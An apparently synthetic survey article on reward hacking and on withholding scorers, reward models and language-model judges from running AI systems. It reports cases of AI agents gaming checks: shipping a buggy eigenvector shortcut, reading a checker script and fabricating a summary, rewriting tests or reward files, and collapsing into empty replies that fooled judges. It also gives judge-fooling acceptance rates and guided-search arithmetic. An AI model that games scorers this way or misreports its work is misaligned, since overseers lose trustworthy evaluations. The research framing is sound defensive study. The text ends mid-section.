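# Withholding scorers and verifiers from running AI systems

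## What it means to withhold a scorer from a running system

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands until it treats a programming task as finished. Given a bug to fix and a test suite it can run, the agent edits the code, runs the tests, reads which ones failed and edits again, usually until all of them pass. Without the tests, in practice it stops when the code looks right. The test suite is a scorer, and withholding a scorer means deliberately preventing the system from submitting work to the scorer that will evaluate it, and usually from seeing the scorer's contents as well. The reason for considering this is safety, because a system that can see its score while it works can also find ways to raise the score that have nothing to do with the task.

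Ordinary engineering advice is to give a running agent a way to check its work. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide for users of its coding agent Claude Code, recommends supplying a check that returns pass or fail, because otherwise "looks done" is the only signal the agent has. Users can name the check in their prompt, or have a separate evaluator re-check a stated goal after every turn. They can also install a script that keeps the agent's turn from ending until the check passes, though Claude Code overrides the script after eight consecutive blocks. These features are already in a deployed product, so withholding scorers would require developers to remove something they have been adding.

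### Scorers, proxies and reward hacking

A scorer is anything that assigns a score or a pass/fail verdict to a system's output. A verifier is a scorer that checks correctness, such as a test suite or a program that checks mathematical proofs. A judge is a language model used as a scorer, typically to assess the output against written criteria. A reward model is a model trained to predict human preference or task success, and its predictions serve as scores. The literature uses these terms more loosely. For example, *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses "score-based verifier" for anything that maps an answer or a recorded run to a number, which includes reward models and many judges.

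A proxy score is the number or verdict a scorer reports, and the true quality is what its designers wanted that score to track. Sun and colleagues describe a case in which the two differ. One task in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, is to write a fast routine that finds the dominant eigenvalue λ of a small matrix A and its eigenvector v, such that Av and λv agree within a tolerance. The benchmark's correctness tests reset their random seed, so they cover only one matrix of each size from 2×2 to 10×10. A speed test generates a hundred more per size but doesn't check the answers. One agent submitted a routine with a shortcut for 2×2 matrices and got full marks. Sun and colleagues' separate verifying system then found a 2×2 matrix, with entries of very different magnitudes, for which the shortcut returns a vector that fails the stated condition. The proxy score reflected correctness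 on only nine matrices, although the task required a routine that works on all of them.

Reward hacking is getting a high score by means the designers did not intend. Sun and colleagues count the eigenvector routine as an instance. This is arguable, because a human programmer could ship the same bug in good faith, although the agent delivered the shortcut even after its own late stress test had turned up a 2×2 failure. Most definitions don't depend on the agent's state of mind. In late 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, took the view that the validity of a measurement depends on the evaluator's intent, regardless of what the model understood or should have understood. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) likewise counts any high-scoring action that developers or users did not intend. *Optimistic Verifiers Get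 Hacked* uses a narrower definition, discussed below, that requires the true objective to fall while the reward rises. Detecting this requires a held-out scorer, a second scorer that evaluators keep from the system and use only to check its results.

### Levels of access

Access to a scorer comes in degrees, the greatest of which is the power to edit it. An agent that can rewrite its tests, or the file that records its reward, can give itself any score, and the score then carries no information about the work. NIST reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models do this during evaluations of software and research ability, often successfully. *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark, guards against this. Its verifier rebuilds the program from the agent's source files, runs it under a user account that can neither write the reward file nor read the expected outputs,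 and kills the agent's remaining processes before computing the reward. A step also earns zero if fewer tests run than the suite declares, so an agent gains nothing by stopping tests from running.

A system that can read the scorer without changing it can copy the expected answers or see which requirements go unchecked. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues gave models a folder of small data-entry tasks, one of them an empty file, along with the script that would check the results. Claude Sonnet 3.7 opened the script, saw that it checked only format, and made up a summary of an article that did not exist. It needed no trial submission to do this. Some tools show models the scorer's code by design. DSPy's *Output Refinement* describes a module named Refine in DSPy, a framework for building programs out of language-model calls. The module has a model read the scoring function's code and write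 hints for the next attempt.

The next kind of access is the ability to submit outputs and get a number back. One of DSPy's example scorers for summaries shows how much this can reveal. It ignores quality and measures only length, taking the summary's distance from 75 words, dividing it by 125, and subtracting the result from 1, with a floor of zero. A system that can query this scorer but not read its formula would find that a summary of 100 words scores 0.80 and one of 90 words scores 0.88. If it guesses that the score rises at a steady rate to a maximum of 1, it can work out the 75-word target from those two queries. Written feedback is even more useful. GEPA, an optimizer that rewrites prompts based on past failures, can run on scores alone, but DSPy's *GEPA in depth* describes the result as "a much weaker version of itself".

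If the same summary scorer has a pass mark of 0.9 and reports only pass or fail, the summaries of 100 and 90 words both fail, and the system cannot tell that the shorter one came closer. Each verdict carries at most one bit of information, although a test suite that reports every test separately provides many bits at once. The UK AI Security Institute's evaluation software lets evaluators choose this level of access. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* describes an agent that gets one attempt by default. If the evaluator allows more, the software runs the task's scorer on each submission and lets the agent continue after a wrong one. How much this helps a guesser depends on the task. A few verdicts are almost no help when the answer is a long secret string, as in a hacking contest, but three attempts at a question with four options let a guesser pass three times in four.

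Below that, a system may have no information about the scorer except that it exists. In *VerifierBench* (2026), for example, agents must write a verifier without access to the reference verifier or the test cases. An agent can test its draft on candidate solutions it invents, and those self-tests are the only evidence it gets. It can also act on a guess about what the unseen scorer rewards.

Last, a system may not know of any scorer, so it can match the scorer's preferences only by accident or habit. Designers do not fully control this level, because a model may infer that it is being tested. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues found that models occasionally wrote this in their reasoning. The rate was extremely low, but they treat it as a lower bound, since a model can notice a test without mentioning it.

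Query access is the ability to submit candidate outputs to a scorer and see the resulting number or verdict. Withholding the scorer removes this access, so the system knows at most that the scorer exists. Blocking edits and reads of the scorer, as *Multi-step SWE* does, is a weaker measure because an agent could still query it without limit.

### Training, offline tuning and run-time search

Developers can use a scorer at three different moments, and withholding touches only one of them.

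During reinforcement learning, a model produces outputs, a scorer rates them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make highly rated outputs more likely. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model can run without the scorer.

Before release, developers can also tune the prompts and the surrounding pipeline. A DSPy optimizer takes a program, a metric and a few example inputs, sometimes only five or ten, and searches for the prompts that maximize the metric. It can also adjust weights, so this kind of tuning is not sharply distinct from training. Users get a fixed prompt that did well on the examples.

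Run-time search happens while the system is working on a user's request. Anthropic's *Define outcomes* describes a product that does this. A developer writes a rubric, a separate grader model checks the agent's work against it and explains which criteria failed, and the agent revises. The cycle runs for three rounds by default and twenty at most. DSPy's BestOfN module runs the model up to N times and returns the first output whose score meets a threshold, or the best one if none does. The software around the model uses the score to select an output, and the model never receives it. The scorer therefore has to be withheld from the whole system.

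The algorithm alone does not show which of these moments is involved. *GEPA* (2025) presents its optimizer mainly as an offline tool, but also tries it as run-time search by passing in the tasks to be solved as if they were training examples. The optimizer can then "overfit" those tasks, which is the aim here because the user wants the best program for each one and does not care whether the prompt works elsewhere. A usable test of whether withholding would remove a scorer is whether it rates the outputs that the user will actually receive.

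Withholding a scorer from a running system does not undo what the model learned in training. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of open-weight models from before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, in eight evaluation settings with loopholes. The later model exploited the loopholes more often in every pair, by 32% to 170%. Averaged over the pairs, the increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others. Part of the increase may reflect greater ability, because some of the earlier models could not get far enough in the harder settings to cheat. The study also cannot separate learned exploits from a general style of reasoning. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) isolates the training effect better by training a small model against deliberately degraded verifiers while an exact verifier scores every output on the side. In one family of experiments,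 training on the flawed verifier lowered true reward in every replication, compared with a control trained on the exact one. The model also learned to pad its answers, and this habit carried over to public software policies outside the synthetic training tasks.

### Drexler's separation of development from service

The idea of keeping development tools separate from the running product predates today's agents. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than one agent that improves itself. A separate research and development process would build, test and upgrade these services. A translation service does not need to contain the tools that produced it, and a stable product is easier to test before release.

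Drexler applies the same separation to reward. He treats the developers, the reinforcement-learning system and the agent it produces as distinct, with different purposes. In his account, reward is a signal that guides training, not a source of value for the agent.

That falls short of a proposal to withhold scorers at run time. Drexler wants predictive models of human approval to guide the actions of services as well as their construction, and suggests that diverse critics screen the answers of very capable question-answering systems. Both would act as scorers on a live system. Drexler comes closest to withholding when discussing how to prevent collusion between AI systems. There, fixed copies without memory handle each problem as a single move, which would also stop a critic's verdict on one answer from shaping the next. Drexler also grants that the levels may not stay separate, giving the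 example of a reinforcement-learning system that has internet access and the objective of maximizing the money that flows into certain accounts. That system can check its score at any time by looking up a bank balance.

### The argument for withholding and two objections

The simplest argument for withholding a scorer is that a system can't optimize against scores it doesn't receive. An output's proxy score is its true quality plus an error, which is positive where the scorer is too generous. A process that tries many outputs and keeps the highest-scoring one favors large positive errors as much as high quality. The harder it selects (that is, the more optimization pressure it applies), the more of the scorer's mistakes it will find. Without the scores, the process has nothing to select on, so it can exploit those mistakes only by luck or through habits left over from training.

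The main objection to withholding a scorer follows from the same sum. Selecting on the score also favors true quality, so a system without the scorer loses that benefit. Sun and colleagues ran one coding agent with and without their verifier, which returned refutations and counterexamples while the agent worked. The agent solved 63 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks alone and 73 with the verifier. On twelve research-level FrontierMath problems, it solved 8 alone and 11 with the verifier. On one of those problems, the agent's first answer was off by about 10⁻¹⁵, too little for a numerical check to catch, and the verifier refuted it by analysis. Each task ran only once per condition, and the verifier made runs about ten times longer, so some of the gain may be due to extra computation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) reports a similar gain from its rubric grader. Compared with an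 ordinary prompting loop, the grader increased the success rate by as much as 10 points, and it helped most on the hardest tasks.

The verifier in Sun and colleagues' experiment was separate from the benchmark's own scorer, which the agent could never access. An agent can evidently benefit a good deal from one scorer while a second, withheld scorer determines whether it has succeeded. This allows a compromise between providing and withholding scorers, if the two scorers do not share the same flaws.

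The other objection is that a system may be able to aim at the score without the scorer. It can write its own tests, as the agents in *VerifierBench* do, and use them as a stand-in for the hidden ones, or it can search for the hidden ones. It can also rely on what training has taught it about graders in general, such as that they often check format and seldom check facts. Training can produce a model that acts on such guesses even if reward is only a training signal, though Drexler's account of reward in those terms would make this seem unlikely. Withholding the scorer would only prevent such a model from checking whether its guess was right.

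## A reward model that picks the best of many answers

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way for a running system to use a scorer. The software around a language model draws N answers to the same prompt, a reward model scores each, and the software returns the highest-scoring one. The language model never sees the scores, so all of the optimization pressure comes from this selection, and N alone controls it. Withholding the reward model amounts to setting N to 1. This simplicity lets researchers measure, and sometimes prove, how much access to a scorer helps and hurts.

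### How far selection moves the answers

The usual measure of optimization pressure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the answers the system returns and those the model would ordinarily give. It is the average, over the returned answers, of the logarithm of each answer's probability after selection divided by its probability before. The divergence is zero when selection leaves the probabilities unchanged, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

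For best-of-N the standard formula is

log N − (N − 1)/N

It follows from the answers' ranks. Let u be the share of the model's ordinary answers that score below a given answer. A random answer is equally likely to have any u between 0 and 1. The winner's u is the largest of N such draws, so its probability density is N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the winner's average of log(N·u^(N−1)), which equals log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N. It is about 1.84 nats for sixteen answers and only about 5.9 for a thousand.

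The formula is exact when scores vary continuously, so that two draws never tie. Otherwise it is only an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*. In their simplest example, a model has two equally likely answers. Selection can at most make the better one certain, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is nearly exact for long answers, because the model is unlikely to write the same one twice. If no answer has a probability above δ, the formula exceeds the true divergence by at most 2N(N − 1)δ.

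Best-of-N also can't make any answer more than N times as likely as it is in a single try, because the software can only return one of the N answers the model wrote. If a model writes some dangerous answer once in a billion tries, best-of-16 returns it at most 16 times in a billion, however highly the reward model rates it.

### What the winner is worth

Suppose each answer's true quality is a draw from a standard normal distribution, and the scorer adds an independent standard normal error. The proxy score is their sum, with a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 16 standard normal draws averages about 1.77, so the highest proxy score among 16 answers averages 1.77 × √2, or about 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the variation in scores, so on average each accounts for half of that highest score. The selected answer's expected true quality is therefore about 1.25, compared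 with 1.77 if the scorer made no errors.

With a thousand answers, the winner's expected proxy score is 4.58 and its expected true quality is 2.29. The scorer now overrates the winner by more, but the winner is still better than before. If errors always behaved like this, picking from more answers would raise expected true quality by less than the proxy score, but would never lower it.

The result changes if the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that the chance of an error above x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Suppose this chance is 1/x² for every x above 1, and quality is still standard normal. Among 10,000 answers, the largest error is typically around 100 and the second largest around 70. Almost no answer's quality is more than 4 away from the average, so differences in quality are too small to offset a gap of 30, and the reward model nearly always picks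 the answer with the largest error. Since error and quality are independent, that answer's expected quality is the same as a random answer's. With only 16 answers, the two largest errors are typically about 4 and 3, so quality still affects which answer is picked. The true gain therefore rises at first and then falls back toward zero as the number of answers grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They consider how the average quality of answers whose proxy score exceeds a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, this average returns to that of unselected answers. If the error has a light enough tail and quality has no upper limit, the average grows without bound. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a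 good one once it becomes a target.

Limiting the KL divergence does not solve the problem when errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues also proved that, in this case, some output distributions have an arbitrarily high average score, almost no divergence from the original model and no gain in quality. These distributions put a small probability on answers with enormous scores. The system rarely gives such answers, so they add little to the divergence, but their scores dominate the average.

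To test whether real reward models have heavy-tailed errors, the same study scored tens of thousands of random or model-written token sequences with two open models, of 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, though the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on random sequences were ambiguous. A search for sequences that this model scored highly also found nothing extreme. Returning the highest-scoring one 1% of the time would require about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible sequences, so it can't rule out more extreme scores.

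### Measured rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) established the pattern experimentally in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed so many quality judgments that collecting them from people would have been too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. For each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the gold model labeled the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, optimized answers against each proxy, and checked the results with the gold model as a held-out scorer.

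The gold score rose at first and later fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted these curves to the gold score:

- best-of-N: d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The researchers chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000, or about 10 nats of divergence. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their gold scores peaked later and higher. More training data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N to reach the same proxy score, so divergence is a poor way to compare the two methods.

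True quality never falls in the example with independent normal errors, so that example does not explain the decline. Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Kwa and colleagues reach a similar conclusion because they found that reward models look light-tailed. Light-tailed errors can still make selection fail if they depend on quality. In one example from Kwa and colleagues, the scorer is exact for very good and very bad answers but adds normal noise with a standard deviation of 2 to the scores of answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The noise is unbiased, yet the highest scores go almost entirely to mediocre answers with large positive errors, and the expected gain falls to zero.

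The 2022 study found no simple rule for how the curves depend on the amount of preference data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the achievable gain grows as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed divergence. When quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, this rule follows from two limits. Even a perfect scorer can't gain more than σ√(2K). The M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, so they can't identify anything better than the best of those, which is only about σ√(2 log 2M) above average.

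They tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy they took the highest gold score over all values of N up to 8,192. The predicted curve explained 97% to 99% of the variation in these peaks when the labels were noise-free. For the smallest proxy, however, a curve in plain log M fit almost exactly as well. The practical advice is to let K grow with log M. Since the divergence of best-of-N is close to log N − 1, N should grow no faster than roughly in proportion to M. Extra data then allows much harder selection but adds little quality, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%.

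### Selecting less hard

These curves suggest keeping the reward model and limiting how much influence it has. Three recent papers do this in different ways.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume only that the reward model is accurate on average, with root-mean-square error ε over the language model's ordinary answers. They prove that best-of-N falls short of a good alternative by at most the sum of two terms, up to constants. The first shrinks like 1/N, because more draws make a good answer more likely to turn up. The second grows like ε√N, and they construct cases in which the loss is that large, up to logarithmic factors.

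A small example shows where the √N comes from. Suppose that quality runs from 0 to 1, ε is 0.05, and the scorer rates 99% of answers correctly but overrates the remaining 1% by 0.5. The average squared error is 0.01 × 0.25, which equals ε². A single draw has only a 1% chance of being overrated, but a hundred draws have a 63% chance of including at least one overrated answer. In general, a flaw that affects one answer in N can be as large as ε√N without raising the average squared error above ε², and N draws will probably include an affected answer.

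Tuning N does not fully solve this. In the worst case, even with the best N, the loss of best-of-N shrinks only as ε^(2/3), so a reward model a thousand times more accurate reduces the loss a hundredfold. Huang and colleagues give an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, whose loss shrinks in proportion to ε. It draws N answers and computes a cutoff score from them. Answers below the cutoff get a weight of zero, and the weight of the others rises linearly with their score. The algorithm then goes through the answers in random order, accepts each with probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one it accepts.

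The linear weights limit how much more likely any answer can become, and a separate parameter sets that limit independently of N. If the limit is tenfold, a flawed answer that the model writes once in a thousand tries can't appear more than about once in a hundred, no matter how many answers the software draws. More computation therefore can't push quality below a guaranteed level.

In experiments on school mathematics, science questions and harder mathematics, the benefit depended on the reward model. When the small model Phi-3-Mini answered school mathematics problems, using the weakest reward model to choose among 8,192 answers lowered accuracy by 5.6% compared with no selection, while the pessimistic algorithm raised it by about 0.9%. With the strongest reward model, plain best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1% and the pessimistic algorithm raised it by 12.4%. Many of the differences were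 within the margin of error, and the researchers had picked the best cap for each case.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, keep the usual selection methods and choose their settings more carefully. They call the point where true quality peaks the hacking threshold. Their procedure, HedgeTune, needs a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true scores, the latter perhaps from a judge too expensive for everyday use. From these scores, it calculates how expected true quality changes with N and finds where the slope is zero. It can also tune a softer rule that picks among the N answers at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λ × score). This rule is effectively ordinary best-of-N when λ is large, and it ignores the reward model when λ = 0.

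HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected true quality has at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. The theorem is stated for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. For example, if answers are good when they score between the 70th and 90th percentiles or in the top 0.1%, and worthless otherwise, best-of-N returns a good answer 20% of the time with one draw, 43% with five, 5% with fifty and 99% with five thousand. The result is guaranteed only if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may often be true, but a developer would have to check it on the calibration sample.

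In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the proxy's ranking of the top 5% of 60,000 answers to one prompt. With about 50 or more draws, the tuned soft rule achieved a true reward about 10% higher than plain best-of-N. They also trained small proxies on labels from a larger reward model, some with a quarter of the labels wrong. When true reward rose and then fell, tuning found the peak. When the proxy conflicts with true reward throughout, the best setting is λ = 0, so tuning can lead to withholding the reward model.

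*From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) describes a method that needs no true scores. The researchers train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal features. The network predicts poorly on unusual answers. Before picking the winner, the software subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from each answer's score. They call this "caution", the reverse of a technique that rewards learning systems for seeking out the unfamiliar. They also consider the algorithm of Huang and colleagues too conservative, because it avoids all unusual answers, including good ones.

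In one case, the reward model's top choice among a thousand answers was a long, wrong solution to a word problem about laundry, and the penalty moved it to 996th place. In another, a short, correct answer rose from 976th place to first. The table shows a 3-billion-parameter model's percentage accuracy at the best N and at N = 512. The predictor was trained only on school mathematics.

| Task | Reward model alone | Penalty alone | Both |
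|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 79.3 → 71.5 | 81.3 → 80.3 | 82.6 → 81.1 |
| Harder mathematics | 11.5 → 8.5 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 12.3 → 10.1 |
| Varied hard reasoning | 17.3 → 1.7 | 22.9 → 22.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |

Caution reduces the decline but does not end it. On the two harder tasks, the system did best when it ignored the reward model and chose the most ordinary-looking answer. This result supports withholding this reward model on tasks it was not built for. But the penalty is itself a scorer, and ordinariness is only a proxy for correctness. Yu and colleagues prove that caution beats best-of-N by a margin that grows at least as fast as √(log N), but only in a simplified setting where true reward is a linear function of the answer and several other strong conditions hold.

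### Search that aims at the grader

The language model in all of these experiments does not aim for a high score. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that the danger is much greater when a system's own goal is a high evaluation. In his setup, an actor proposes plans and a grader rates them, for example by predicting how many diamonds each plan will produce. If the actor is looking for the plan with the highest rating, a plan that tricks the grader into predicting a vast number of diamonds serves that goal better than one that really makes some, even though the designers may hope that the actor will come to care about diamonds. The actor is therefore searching for the grader's errors, whatever the grader was built to measure. Turner compares a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother judging him hard-working, and only the second has a reason to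 deceive her.

Turner argued that a better grader would not be enough. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident that the same holds for a grader somewhat smarter than the actor. He recommended giving up designs that motivate an agent to get high ratings and rejected patches such as adding more graders.

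One critic objected that the argument was too broad, since a grader that accepts only a single, fully specified plan can't be fooled. Turner agreed, and limited the claim to cases where people want a plan they could not have specified themselves. Another critic replied that search against a learned evaluator is sometimes unavoidable. If there is no human behavior to copy and no efficient way to learn by trial and error, a system has to plan using some learned estimate of reward, and Go programs do this successfully. But the rules of Go determine who won, so training can correct the evaluator against real results, a check that a reward model for helpfulness lacks.

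Another option in the debate was to restrain the actor while it runs. The objection was that such a system is safe only while the restraint holds, and that anyone who understood the actor's reasoning well enough to restrain it could use that understanding to give it better aims.

The argument mostly doesn't apply to best-of-N when N is small. Turner exempts a person who thinks of a few plans and picks the one that feels best, because they aren't looking for the highest possible rating. Choosing among 16 ordinary answers is similar. As N grows, the software comes closer to searching everything the model could write, and it finds rarer and larger flaws in the reward model. Removing the reward model ends this search, but an actor that wanted high ratings would still want them after losing access to the grader.

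### Taking the reward model away or using it less

Moderate selection usually gives better answers on average than withholding the reward model. The best-of-N curve that Gao and colleagues fitted peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, where d is the square root of the divergence. Selection therefore becomes worse than no selection only beyond four times the divergence at the peak. If the peak is at 2 nats, the best N is about 19, and withholding becomes the better choice only if a developer draws more than 8,000 answers. With a near-perfect checker in place of a reward model, selection may never become worse than withholding. A poor reward model can do harm much sooner, as in the cases where the best λ is zero.

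The advantage of withholding the scorer is that developers don't need to know its flaws. HedgeTune requires true scores, the best cap for the pessimistic algorithm depends on quantities that developers usually don't know, and the right N can differ from prompt to prompt. Withholding also removes the risk that a rare and harmful answer wins because of a scoring error. That risk is small when N is small, since best-of-16 can make such an answer at most 16 times as likely. For ordinary uses, a small N and an occasional check by a held-out scorer seem better than giving up the gain from picking the best answer. This evidence comes from experiments with fairly small models, not deployed products, and none involved deliberate attempts to mislead the reward model.

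Withholding the reward model at run time achieves much less if developers have already trained the answering model on answers the reward model selected. This is common practice. Beirami and colleagues note that the developers of Llama 2 further fine-tuned it on best-of-N outputs, and they cite several methods for training a model to imitate best-of-N directly. If the imitation is perfect, a single answer from the new model has the same distribution as the answer the reward model would pick from N of the old model's answers. The new model's divergence from the old one, expected proxy score and true quality are then the same as under selection, and the reward model's mistakes affect its answers just as much.

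Repeating the process compounds the selection pressure. In a second round with N = 16, each of the 16 answers is already equivalent to the best of 16, so picking the best of them matches best-of-256. A third round matches best-of-4,096. The finished model generates one answer without a scorer, but its answers are as far from the original model's as if the software had picked each one from thousands.

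## A language-model judge that can be asked again and again

In best-of-N sampling, the scores cannot affect what the language model writes. Many agents instead revise a draft after each verdict from a judge, as in Anthropic's rubric product. Because each verdict shapes the next draft, the system can find the judge's errors much faster than it would by writing independent drafts.

### Revision as a black-box attack

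Security researchers call an attack "black-box" when the attacker can only submit inputs to the target and read its outputs. In the simplest version, the attacker proposes a change, keeps it if the verdict improves, and repeats. An agent that revises its work against a judge runs the same loop. Even if the agent doesn't intend an attack, the loop keeps whatever the judge rates higher, so if the judge overrates a confident tone, the agent will keep drafts that sound confident.

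*AdvJudge-Zero* (2025) documents an unintended case in reinforcement learning, where the loop changes the model's weights rather than a draft. In 20 training runs on mathematics problems, the judge wrongly accepted 13,190 outputs, about 8% of the total. Empty outputs made up 88% of those wrongly accepted. In one run, the model wrote coherent solutions for 150 steps, but then its answers shortened rapidly, and by step 170 it was submitting empty text.

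Deliberate practice also worked in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026), where a model allowed to practice against a safety screen for training data eventually passed it.

### What each kind of verdict reveals

A pass/fail verdict usually carries much less than its maximum of one bit of information. If a judge passes 1% of drafts, a verdict carries about 0.08 bits on average, because failure was almost certain.

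A pairwise preference also has only two possible values, but it can be far more useful. If the judge compares each draft with the previous one, every verdict shows whether the last change helped, which is enough feedback to run the loop. If the judge instead compares each draft with the same strong rival, the preference works like a pass/fail verdict.

A score from 1 to 10 reveals up to 3.3 bits, but less if the judge gives nearly everything a 7 or an 8. It also shows how much a change helped. Judges can also rank several answers at once. Four answers have 24 possible orders, so ranking them reveals up to 4.6 bits. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026) lists rankings as a type of judge output, along with scores, selections and written rationales.

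Some interfaces also return the probability that the judge assigned to each possible verdict, which gives the search a fine-grained score instead of a one-bit verdict. If an edit raises a draft's chance of winning from 2% to 3%, the draft will still almost always lose, but the search can detect the improvement.

A written critique can name the fault and suggest a repair, so the system doesn't have to find out by trial which of many possible changes matters. Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026) tested whether this helps in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*. They used GEPA to tune the prompts of an agent that writes reports with citations. The scorer checked whether the answer was right, whether each link worked, and whether the source was relevant and supported the claim. GEPA received written feedback on each point in one version and a single number in another. The researchers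 ran each version twice and tested the resulting prompts on 120 tasks about new topics.

Tuning on the itemized feedback produced gains that carried over to the new topics, while tuning on the single number left the agent worse than before. Itemizing the feedback mattered more than how fine the score scale was, and scoring each answer three times did not improve transfer. In a larger test of the itemized version, the average reward on 500 new tasks rose from 0.70 to 0.78, and the gain held under a judge from a different model family. This was offline tuning, but it complicates the idea that a more informative scorer is more dangerous. GEPA could use the single number to select candidates, but the number didn't show what to fix. A developer who cuts feedback down to a bare score may reduce the legitimate benefit more than the hacking.

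### How many tries a wrong pass takes

Suppose that a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers and that its errors are independent, so every new bad answer has a fresh 1% chance. The chance that at least one of n bad answers gets through is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of bad answers, and its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one bad answer is 1% for one try, 63% for 100 and more than 99% for 500. A judge that is adequate for a single check therefore offers almost no protection against a system that can query it 500 times, which is one reason to limit queries.

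Guided search needs fewer tries than blind guessing. Suppose a bad answer passes only if it has two particular features, each of which appears in one in ten random drafts. A system that sees only pass/fail verdicts needs 100 tries on average. If the judge instead returns a score that rises when either feature is present, the system can find one feature, keep it, and then look for the other, which takes about ten tries per feature, or 20 in total. With six such features, guided search takes 60 tries on average, compared with a million for blind guessing.

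Correlated errors change this calculation, and sometimes they make the judge harder to fool. Suppose the judge accepts any answer on one question in a hundred and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but 500 tries at a question are now no more likely to get a bad answer accepted than one try is. If the judge instead accepts one particular kind of bad answer on every question, finding that kind may take a hundred tries, but it then works on the first try at every later question.

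*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested several small open judges on 100 pairs of answers. Asking again with the answers in the same order changed none of the verdicts, while swapping the order changed between 19 and 47, depending on the judge. A system therefore gains nothing by resubmitting identical work to such a judge, but a change unrelated to quality can give it another chance at a favorable verdict.

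In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe how one of their own training runs collapsed into short, empty phrases that the judge kept rewarding. They then submitted the same ten replies with no content, such as a punctuation mark or a stock opening phrase, to a range of judges on five sets of questions. The judges were given the correct answer and only had to decide whether the reply matched it. The table shows the percentage of these replies that each judge accepted.

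| Judge | Average, all sets | Worst reply and set | Average, school arithmetic | Average, competition mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.6 | 53.6 | 21.5 | 3.6 |
| o1 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 17.6 | 0.4 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4 | 57.7 | 4.7 | 28.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6 | 95.1 | 83.4 | 89.1 |
| Small judge retrained by Zhao and colleagues | 0.1 | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

These rates are far above the 1% in the example, and the errors cluster. o1 was much easier to fool on school arithmetic than on competition problems, while the reverse was true of Claude 4 Sonnet. The same few replies fooled judges from several companies, so a system could learn them from one judge and use them on another.

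Polling the judge does not reliably fix the problem. When Zhao and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter judge reason step by step and took a majority vote over five verdicts, its false acceptances on school arithmetic rose from 13% to 88%. Retraining with 20,000 added examples of opening sentences labeled as wrong worked much better. The new judge rejected nearly all ten replies and remained about as accurate on ordinary answers. All the commercial judges in the table are now old, and the retraining covers one family of errors that the researchers already knew about.

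### Attacks with and without the judge's feedback

If queries were what made judges easy to fool, attacks that use feedback should clearly beat attacks that don't. The evidence is mixed.

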